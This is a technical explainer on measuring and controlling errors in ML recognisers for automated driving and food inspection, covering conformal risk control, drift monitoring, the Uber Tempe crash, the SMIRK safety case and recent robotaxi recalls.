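A recogniser can answer "uncertain" instead of "red" or "not red" if the rest of the system can handle that answer. The car could slow down and take more images, and a food line could send the pack to a worker. Let *c*_A be the cost of this response. Answering "uncertain" has the lowest expected cost when *c*_A is lower than both *p* · *c*_miss and (1 − *p*) · *c*_FA. If slowing down costs 0.1, a false alarm still costs 1 and a miss still costs 999, the car should drive on when the probability of red is below about 0.0001, stop when it is above 0.9, and slow down in between.

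A miss rate can be misleading when a component is allowed to abstain. Suppose a recogniser misses 10 of 1,000 red lights. Its developers then let it abstain on 50 lights, including 8 it would have missed. It now misses 2 of the remaining 950, so its miss rate on the lights it classifies falls from 1% to about 0.2%. This makes the car safer only if it handles the other 50 lights safely. A supplier should therefore state how often the component abstains, as well as how often it is wrong when it answers.

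A system also has to respond to uncertainty quickly enough. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, according to the National Academies, the perception system kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The system could label an object as unknown, but doing so did not make the car stop in time.

Abstention based on probabilities fails when the model is confidently wrong, which can happen with inputs unlike its training data. The National Academies' 2025 report gives several examples in which the task stayed the same but the inputs changed. A learned controller for racing drones beat a human champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after someone slightly changed the course. Models trained on images from certain MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from others, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia did poorly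 on data from different hospitals.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to recognise them without being given the right answer. One approach measures how far the network's internal activity for a new image is from its activity for the training images. If the distance is large, the detector marks the image as unfamiliar and the car treats it as uncertain. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022), a collection of worked examples, has an appendix on one such measure, called surprise adequacy.

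The detector needs its own threshold. If it marks 1% of ordinary images as unfamiliar and the camera takes ten images a second, it will raise about six false alarms a minute, so developers usually have to combine several images or accept that the detector will miss some strange ones. It may also flag irrelevant changes and miss important ones. An advertisement on a passing bus can look new to the network without affecting the traffic light, while a snow-covered red lamp may look like an ordinary unlit one. The detector is a useful additional check, but a low rate of unfamiliar images doesn't show that the recogniser is classifying images correctly.

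### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a model's training data less relevant. For example, a city may replace its bulb traffic lights with LED ones, which give off less heat, so snow stays on them longer. The same model then misses more red lights in winter. AIST's upkeep requirement covers changes in the surroundings, changes in the equipment that supplies the input, and updates to the model itself.

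Sensor faults can cause harmful outputs but are easy to overlook. Japan AISI's 2026 guidebook lists several from the standard ISO 8000-210, including a constant offset from the true value, slow drift, repetition of a single value, and a delay between an event and its recording. A camera that keeps sending the same image of a green light could cause an accident however good the model is. Conventional software can often detect such a fault, for instance by checking that successive images differ while the car is moving.

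Changes in the surroundings are harder to detect. A monitor can track the inputs, such as the share of dark images, or the outputs, such as how often the recogniser detects red. This is quick because nobody has to label anything, but the share of dark images also rises every winter, and a change in the inputs may not affect accuracy. Comparing the outputs with correct answers is more reliable but takes longer.

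The delay depends on how many cases people check. Suppose the recogniser normally misses one red light in 10,000, snow on the new lamps raises this to one in 1,000, and staff check 1,000 red lights a day. Over ten days, they would expect ten misses instead of the usual one. An alarm that goes off at four misses in ten days would detect the change about 99% of the time and would go off in about 2% of normal ten-day periods. If staff checked 1,000 red lights a month, collecting the same evidence would take ten months, and the snow would have melted by then.

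Once the team knows about the change, it can collect new images and retrain the model. AIST warns that an update may improve the average and still make the recogniser fail at a junction it used to read correctly. It therefore wants teams to repeat the original tests and add new ones. Repeating the tests may be impossible if privacy rules forbid teams to keep the images, so AIST has them determine which data they may store before release. The fourth edition also treats operating records as evidence for people outside the company, who otherwise see only how the company developed the product.

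Some components keep learning in the field, without people testing each update first. AIST suggests using conventional software to keep their outputs within a normal range, and returning to an earlier model or stopping when performance falls. A carmaker that can test updates first has little reason to accept the added risk of learning in the field.

### Conformal risk control

The cost formula gives the best threshold when the model's probabilities are right, but developers often can't be sure that they are. They can instead use conformal risk control, which chooses the threshold from observed errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that this method keeps the expected loss on a new case below a bound the developers choose, even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

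The developers need *n* calibration cases with known answers that they didn't use for training. They choose a setting λ, where a higher value makes the component more cautious. For the traffic lights, λ can be 1 minus the reporting threshold. Let *R*(λ) be the average loss on the calibration cases, *B* the largest possible loss on one case, and α the bound. The method takes the smallest λ for which

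*n* / (*n* + 1) · *R*(λ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the calibration cases are 999 red lights, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the bound is 1%. The condition becomes (misses + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the developers can allow at most 9 misses. They start with a high reporting threshold and lower it until the recogniser misses no more than 9 lights.

The extra 1 is the next red light, which the method counts in advance as a miss. Adding it to the calibration cases makes 1,000 lights, of which the recogniser misses at most 10. If the next light is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the 10 is at most 1%.

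In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels the model missed, then calibrated the method on 1,000 images and tested it on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The method therefore kept within the limit on average without being much more cautious than necessary, though the share missed was above 10% in many individual splits.

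This variation arises because the theorem's guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. If many teams each calibrated a traffic-light recogniser on their own 999 red lights, their miss rates would average about 1%, but nearly half of the teams would have a true rate above 1%, and about 4% would have one above 1.6%. A carmaker that needs confidence in its own recogniser therefore needs a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average.

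The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, future cases must resemble the calibration cases. This assumption fails if the developers calibrate in summer and the car drives in winter, or if an attacker looks for inputs that the component gets wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of changed conditions, but to make a correction, developers generally need to know something about how the conditions have changed.

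Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 0.4% of red lights occur in snow, about 4 of the 999 calibration cases will show snow. The recogniser can miss all 4 and stay within its limit of 9 misses. A bound of 1% for snow alone would need at least 99 red lights in snow and no misses among them. The method doesn't limit false alarms either. With a poor model, the threshold may have to be so low that the car stops at every light.

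A further condition is that a more cautious setting must never increase the loss on any case. Misses meet this condition, since lowering the reporting threshold can't turn a reported red light into a missed one. The error rate among the answers that remain after abstention doesn't meet it, since if 2 of 100 answers are wrong and a more cautious setting withholds 20 of the correct ones, the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

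If a more cautious setting can increase the loss, a simple remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the component far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with correcting only the average loss. Correcting the average gives a lower curve, but the threshold rule used with it omits the allowance for the next case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition that more caution never increases the loss with stability, meaning roughly that adding or removing one calibration case has little effect on the loss. Developers could then control a wider range of losses if they can show that their way of choosing the setting is stable.

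### What a clean test shows

After choosing a threshold, the developers test the finished component on new data. To be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 red lights, they need about 30,000 independent red-light trials without a miss, according to the 3/*n* rule. If the component misses one, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Conformal risk control can reach the same bound with 9,999 calibration cases and no misses, because its guarantee covers only the average miss rate across possible calibration sets. The larger test gives 95% confidence that this particular recogniser meets the bound.

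Even a recogniser that misses only one red light in 100,000, ten times better than required, would fail a 30,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts make a pass by chance more likely. If a company tests twenty recognisers that each miss exactly one light in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the company finds a miss and retrains on that image, it can't count the same test again. AIST's requirement to fix the pass mark in advance helps, but the company also has to report every attempt.

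The 30,000 trials also have to be independent and match the conditions of use. All the images from one approach count as about one trial, and a thousand approaches to the same junction are weak evidence about other junctions. If the trials follow Tokyo's weather, about 120 of them will be in snow. Even with no misses in those, the test would only support a claim that the miss rate in snow is below about 2.4%. It is therefore strong evidence for ordinary days but weak evidence for snow, the case that worried the risk analysts.

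### Diligence or low risk

Most of AIST's requirements concern what developers do and record, so a critic could argue that meeting them proves diligence rather than low risk. AIST's own wording supports this criticism, since Oiwa calls the approach "process-based quality management" in *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems*. Two teams could carry out every check for AISL 1, yet one team's recogniser could miss one red light in 100 and the other's one in 10,000, because AIST sets no miss rate for that level.

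One argument for examining the development process is that tests have gaps only the process can reveal. If a team forgets about snow, snow will be missing from both the training data and the test data, and the recogniser may pass every test. A list of the cases it should handle makes the gap visible. Process evidence can also help when a team can't run enough trials. Suppose a recogniser misses either one red light in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and it passes 3,000 trials without a miss. If good development practice had already made the better rate 50% likely, the trials raise that to about 95%. If the better rate was only 10% likely beforehand, they raise it to about 68%.

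The weakness of this reply is its 50% figure, which assumes that teams following the guideline build better components. AIST gives no data on how much better. The worked examples in its *Reference Guide* can't supply that data, because AIST describes the systems in them as "fictional and experimental". The examples show that engineers can apply the checks, but nobody has used those systems on a road or in a factory.

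The objection is stronger against some checks than others. A team learns almost nothing about the miss rate by recording which method it used against overfitting. Coverage is more closely related to the risk, and a team can test the connection by training the recogniser with and without the additional snow images and comparing the two versions on separate images of snow. If the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, the coverage check has reduced risk in that product by a measured amount. AIST doesn't require this comparison, but it would take little extra work once the team has collected the images.

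## Missed obstacles in automated driving

A car's object recogniser can cause a collision by missing an object, misclassifying it or reporting it too late. Most of these errors hurt nobody, so a team that wants to measure safety has to work out which ones are dangerous.

### When an error is harmful

Whether a report is too late depends on the car's speed and brakes. A car travelling at speed *v*, which takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, needs this distance to stop:

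*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 18 metres to stop at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 70 km/h. If the recogniser first detects a standing pedestrian at 25 metres, the car can stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 70 km/h.

Mistaking one type of obstacle for another does harm when the rest of the system treats the two types differently. Planning software may predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane will keep moving along it, but that a pedestrian may cross. If the recogniser classifies a crossing pedestrian as a bicycle, the car may carry on as if the lane ahead will stay clear.

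An obstacle can be defined as missed if the car is on course to hit it and, by the last moment at which the car could avoid a collision, the recogniser has not reported it with a position and type that would make the car respond. This definition covers all three errors.

### Why average scores are a poor guide

Developers usually rate detectors by recall, the share of real objects they find, and precision, the share of their detections that are real objects. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds. All three measures count every object equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give the example of two other cars, one heading straight for the automated car and one driving away from it at a higher speed. Missing either lowers recall by the same amount, though only missing the first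 could cause a crash. They weighted objects by distance, path and time to the closest approach, then compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. In several settings, the detectors with the best standard scores did not have the best weighted scores.

A simpler remedy is to calculate recall separately for objects that pose an imminent, a potential or no risk of collision, as *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes. Detecting a dozen parked cars then no longer offsets missing a car directly ahead.

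Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure each miss by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required braking is

Δ*v*² / (2(*R* − Δ*v* · *t*))

where Δ*v* is the speed at which the car is closing in, *R* is the distance and *t* is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary object 40 metres ahead requires 2.7 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. At 20 metres it requires 6.1, which is emergency braking. At 100 km/h, the object at 40 metres requires 12.2, more than most cars can manage. An object that is moving away requires none. The score for a miss is the highest value reached while the detector was missing the object, and Kaul and colleagues call it critical from 4 upwards.

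They tested three detectors on nuScenes. For false alarms, they added up the speed that the car would lose by braking for objects that weren't there. The results for cars were:

| Detector | Cars missed for some time | Critical misses | Non-existent cars reported | Total speed lost to them (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
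| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

Between 21% and 24% of the missed cars were critical. That is probably a large overestimate, because the method ignores lanes and kerbs when it selects possible collisions. About 90% of the critical misses never came within 1.75 metres of the car's line of travel, and they were typically more than 20 metres to the side. If that share is similar for each detector, only about 2% of the missed cars both required hard braking and were in the way, and a recall figure depends almost entirely on the other 98%.

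Counting false alarms can mislead in the same way. CenterPoint reported more non-existent cars than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, because its false reports were shorter or less urgent. BEVFusion had by far the fewest false alarms and the most critical misses, but this doesn't show that it is the least safe, because Kaul and colleagues used the same confidence threshold for all three detectors, whose scores aren't comparable. A lower threshold would have given BEVFusion fewer misses and more false alarms. They recommend the measure for finding errors worth examining, but say it is unsuitable for certifying a car.

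Pedestrians are harder to score than cars because they can change direction at once. The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. It doesn't flag a pedestrian standing at the kerb, who isn't on a collision course until stepping off. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that time to collision flagged only 3% of the critical pedestrians in simulated accident scenes. The paper's own measure, based on everywhere a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk, flagged 45%. Some of this improvement may come from how the test was set up, because software also decided which pedestrians were critical, and one of the two methods it used relies on a similar estimate of where people could walk. A safety score weighted by the new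 measure would still give no weight to more than half of the critical pedestrians.

### From a weak model to a hazardous car

A recogniser can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a car that satisfies it can still be dangerous because it doesn't perceive its surroundings well enough, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed, a field known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

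Engineers who use the standard trace a hazard through a chain of causes:

1. A part has a weakness, either in its specification or in its performance. For example, the training data for a recogniser include few pedestrians with a low sun behind them.
2. A triggering condition exposes the weakness. The car turns west at sunset while someone is crossing.
3. The part produces a wrong output. The recogniser reports an empty road.
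4. The vehicle behaves hazardously. The car keeps its speed.

When sun glare makes the model miss a person in the car's path, that person is harmed if they can't get out of the way. Developers can prevent this by training the model on more images taken against the sun. They can also leave the model unchanged and keep the car off the road at sunset, add a radar, which doesn't depend on light, or make the car slow down when glare fills the image.

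Developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and then search for others. They add each one they find to the known scenarios and change the design if the risk is too high. They stop when they judge that the remaining risk is small enough. That judgement includes an estimate of how often the car will meet a dangerous situation that nobody has listed, and this estimate is the hardest part to support with evidence.

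ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI part from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the datasets, and analyse how errors in data or training could affect the output. They also monitor the part after release and compile the evidence into an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 adds most at the first step of the chain, where the weakness enters the model. It doesn't prescribe a miss rate, so a carmaker still has to work one out for its own vehicle.

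### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at about 70 km/h with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

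| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
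| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

(The car had begun to slow slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.)

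The sensors detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, and the car needed only about 33 metres to stop. The recogniser registered her but kept changing its label for her and never settled on "pedestrian".

The software that predicted her path made this error much worse. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and started again. Two positions a second apart are enough to tell that something is moving sideways, whatever it is. She was walking steadily towards the car's path throughout, but without her earlier positions the software assumed that an object labelled "other" was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

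Even a correct label might not have been enough. Uber's engineers had made no provision for pedestrians walking across the road away from a crossing, so the software would not have predicted from the label alone that she would cross. It could have predicted her path from her movement, but only if the recogniser had kept labelling her a pedestrian. The NTSB also partly blames the missing provision for the wrong labels, though it states that the system could identify pedestrians. In ISO 21448's terms, the missing provision was a weakness in the specification, and a person crossing in the middle of the block was the triggering condition. Uber could have foreseen this condition, because its test operators had met people crossing there and its training covered such encounters.

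Uber deliberately delayed hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not warn the operator during that second. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

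Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at just under 70 km/h. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how fast it could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h, if she had still been in the way.

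The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which would have served as an external check, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-track testing with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also either avoided the impact or made it much slower.

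The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and brake. The operator spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving. Even with perfect reactions to everything in view, this operator would have covered only about two thirds of sudden hazards, whereas AIST seems to require about 90% coverage for one step of its discount for human oversight. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras.

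The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The crash might have been prevented by a stable, correct label, software that kept track of where an object had been, Volvo's own automatic braking, or a second operator. In a later simulation, Uber's revised system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber had changed several things by then, so we can't tell from the simulation which mattered most.

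The crash also exposes a gap in how developers specify a recogniser. Under a requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians by 50 metres, this case would have counted as a success if "detect" meant finding an object, and a failure if it meant naming it correctly. Neither definition measures how often the label changed, and those changes made the path prediction fail. Test mileage would not have helped much either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect record over that many trips would support only a claim of at most one such crash in about 17,000 trips.

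### SMIRK: a safety case for one component

Carmakers rarely publish the full safety evidence for a recogniser, but Borg and colleagues released the software, images and safety case for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car.

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method with six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, and then assemble evidence about the data, the training, the tests of the finished model and its behaviour once installed. Each stage ends with an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. The complete case has 34 documents and datasets, even though SMIRK operates only on a straight rural road, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic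 and at most one pedestrian.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a trained detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of fixed rules rejects absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

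#### From one requirement to numbers

SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian can kill, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also kill, for example if another car is close behind, and the driver can't prevent it. Borg and colleagues therefore gave the machine-learning component two safety requirements. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject objects that don't resemble its training data.

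They turned these into numerical limits. The table gives four of them, with the results on 208,884 test images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
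| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second. Its largest error was 13 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

The distances fit the task, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages have a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted them from earlier research and an example in AMLAS, then checked that SMIRK worked with them, rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of collisions. The 7% miss rate is a share of images, and the camera takes dozens of images of each pedestrian, so it is much less serious than missing 7% of pedestrians. The danger depends on whether the misses come close together, so the limit on runs of five images is the most useful of the four.

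That limit appears in two versions. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, while the table of results allows 3%. The complete component scored 2.3%, so it meets only the looser limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, which is true only if 3% is the intended limit.

#### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

The detector alone gave too many false detections, so SMIRK depends on the second model, an autoencoder. This neural network compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned only from the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and others badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

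When the check used the whole camera image, the background hid the differences between objects, so the team cropped the image to the area around each object and stretched it to the proportions of a pedestrian. The check was unreliable at close range, so they turned it off below 10 metres. In the tests, it rejected every sphere, cube, cone and pyramid the team had placed on the road, and false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23.

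Adding an autoencoder to reject unfamiliar objects raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. In the team's earlier tests during development, it had added only 20 misses. The later tests used three figures that the team had kept out of all earlier data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The autoencoder had probably never been trained on anything like the worker's clothing, so it classed him as an unfamiliar object. The average across the three figures still met the limit because the other two caused few extra misses.

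Once SMIRK has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps that classification whatever later images contain. This prevents the car from reversing a correct rejection of a traffic cone, but it also means that one bad image of a road worker can cancel braking for the whole encounter. Uber's software had the opposite fault, discarding too much information when an object's label changed.

Not braking for unfamiliar objects is defensible only because a driver is still in charge and other systems are supposed to handle animals and vehicles. A driverless car should slow down by default when it can't identify what is in its lane.

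The detector alone missed 16% of the pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, another weakness that the averages don't show. These pedestrians probably account for nearly all of its misses within 50 metres. People at the edge of the picture are often just stepping into the road.

#### Tests of the whole system

The team then ran SMIRK in simulated traffic. Six features of a scene, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations, and the team used pairwise coverage to reduce these to 25 tests. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hardly slowed. The recogniser's output was correct both times, so a better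 model would not have prevented either collision.

In 13 further tests with geometric shapes, the car never braked. Four of the pedestrian tests used the road worker, and SMIRK braked for him each time, so these tests did not show the problem found in the image data. Missing no pedestrians in 25 tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%. Image tests and whole-system tests therefore complement each other, since they exposed different problems, namely a group that the component often rejects in single images and collisions in simulated drives that no recogniser could prevent.

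Borg and colleagues found the simulator most limiting for objects that aren't pedestrians. A simulated road contains only the objects someone adds, so SMIRK has learned to tell people from cylinders but has never been shown a dog, a poster of a person or a shop-window dummy.

Real images are more varied than simulated ones. AIST has tried its checks on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving videos from the University of California, Berkeley, with labels for the weather, the type of road and the time of day. A team can use these labels to count the images of rain at night, for instance, and to measure a recogniser's miss rate for pedestrians in those conditions. But the collection marks objects with boxes on a flat image and doesn't give their distances, so a team can't use it to find out how many of the missed pedestrians the car was about to hit.

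### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, a company must recall vehicles that have a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means installing new software. In May 2025, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain across a driveway is easy to overlook because it takes up very few pixels in a camera image.

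The larger recalls of 2026 concern closed roads. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had entered closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, counted every recalled car as defective, as is usual for a software fault.

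In late November, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. This restriction breaks the ISO 21448 chain at the triggering condition. The recogniser is no better at detecting closed lanes, but the cars no longer drive where they would need to detect them.

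Smoke is another triggering condition. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July because smoke could confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). A team that lists only kinds of weather when planning its data would leave out smoke, although a car in a city will eventually pass a fire. NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how automated cars respond to emergencies.

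Recalls are weaker evidence about components than the Tempe investigation, because regulators start from what the vehicle did. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus may have failed to recognise the flashing lights, or it may have recognised them but applied the wrong rule. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company, which reported no collisions, issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software.

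This suggests the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The period after the fix lasted almost a year, and the number of incidents depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed 5 of 1,000 stopped buses before the fix and 15 of 10,000 after it. Three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.15%. Even the lower rate might be unacceptable, because children often cross the road in front of a stopped school bus.

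## Missed foreign objects in food inspection

Foreign objects in food include shards of glass, splinters of wood, pieces of conveyor belt, and bones in fillets sold as boneless. The harmful output occurs when the component passes a contaminated pack as clean, which AIST lists among its three examples of safety failures. A false alarm rejects a good pack, so the maker loses the food or pays someone to check it. Contamination is so rare on most lines that developers have few real examples to learn from, and nearly all rejected packs are good.

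### From the belt to the reject bin

In poultry plants, rubber, plastic and metal get into the meat during deboning, trimming, portioning and packing, according to *Deep Learning Model Compression and Hardware Acceleration for High-Performance Foreign Material Detection*. A typical inspection station near the end of the line works like this:

1. A conveyor belt carries the packs past a sensor, ideally one at a time.
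2. The sensor measures each pack. It may be an ordinary camera, an X-ray scanner, a near-infrared camera or a metal detector.
3. A trained model scores the measurement, and a threshold turns the score into "clean" or "contaminated".
4. Software tracks the pack and triggers an air jet or a pusher arm when the pack reaches it.
5. A worker may re-check the rejected packs, the accepted packs or both.

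The ML component only scores and classifies packs, so a contaminated one can get through even when the model is right. If packs travel 30 centimetres apart at one metre per second, a reject signal that arrives 0.3 seconds late removes the next pack and lets the contaminated one through. In their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, Xu and Lu (2026) therefore want factories to follow known test objects past the reject mechanism. They also count a contaminated pack as missed if the sensor never took a usable image of it.

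The belt's speed also limits image quality. Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues (2024) explain in *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* that, to avoid blur, an X-ray exposure has to be much shorter than the time the belt takes to move by one pixel. Their laboratory scanner had pixels of 0.15 millimetres and a shortest exposure of 20 milliseconds, which would suit only a belt moving well below 7.5 millimetres a second. A factory needs larger pixels, a stronger X-ray tube or a shorter distance between the tube and the detector, so laboratory results don't apply directly to factories.

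### What the sensor can detect

An X-ray image is a map of how much radiation gets through. For a uniform material of thickness *L*, the intensity falls from *I*₀ to

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−μ*L*)

where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. An object shows up only if it absorbs more or less than the food it displaces. The table gives rounded values of μ for X-rays of 50 kiloelectronvolts, and the effect of a piece 2 millimetres thick inside meat.

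| Material | μ per centimetre | X-rays getting through, compared with meat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 0.24 | The same |
| Polyethylene | 0.19 | 1% more |
| Dry wood | 0.13 | 2% more |
| Window glass | 0.9 | 12% fewer |
| Steel | 15 | 95% fewer |

The polyethylene changes the image as much as making the fillet 0.4 millimetres thinner at that point would. Fillets vary in thickness by much more than that, so a model must rely almost entirely on the shape of the piece. Bone absorbs more than meat, but chicken ribs are thin and the birds are too young for their bones to have hardened fully, so small bone fragments are faint as well.

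Other sensors miss different objects. Metal detectors find only metal and can miss small fragments deep in meat, while near-infrared light doesn't penetrate far, as *Hyperspectral Imaging for Identifying Foreign Objects on Pork Belly* points out. An ordinary camera records only the surface. In a boxed meal, foreign objects are also hard to distinguish from the many foods with different colours, textures and shiny patches, as *Vision-Based Automated Inspection of Box Meals for Food Portion Defects* describes. To detect both steel and soft plastic, a factory probably needs two kinds of sensor, because a model can't find an object that doesn't show up in its input.

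### Detection by material and size

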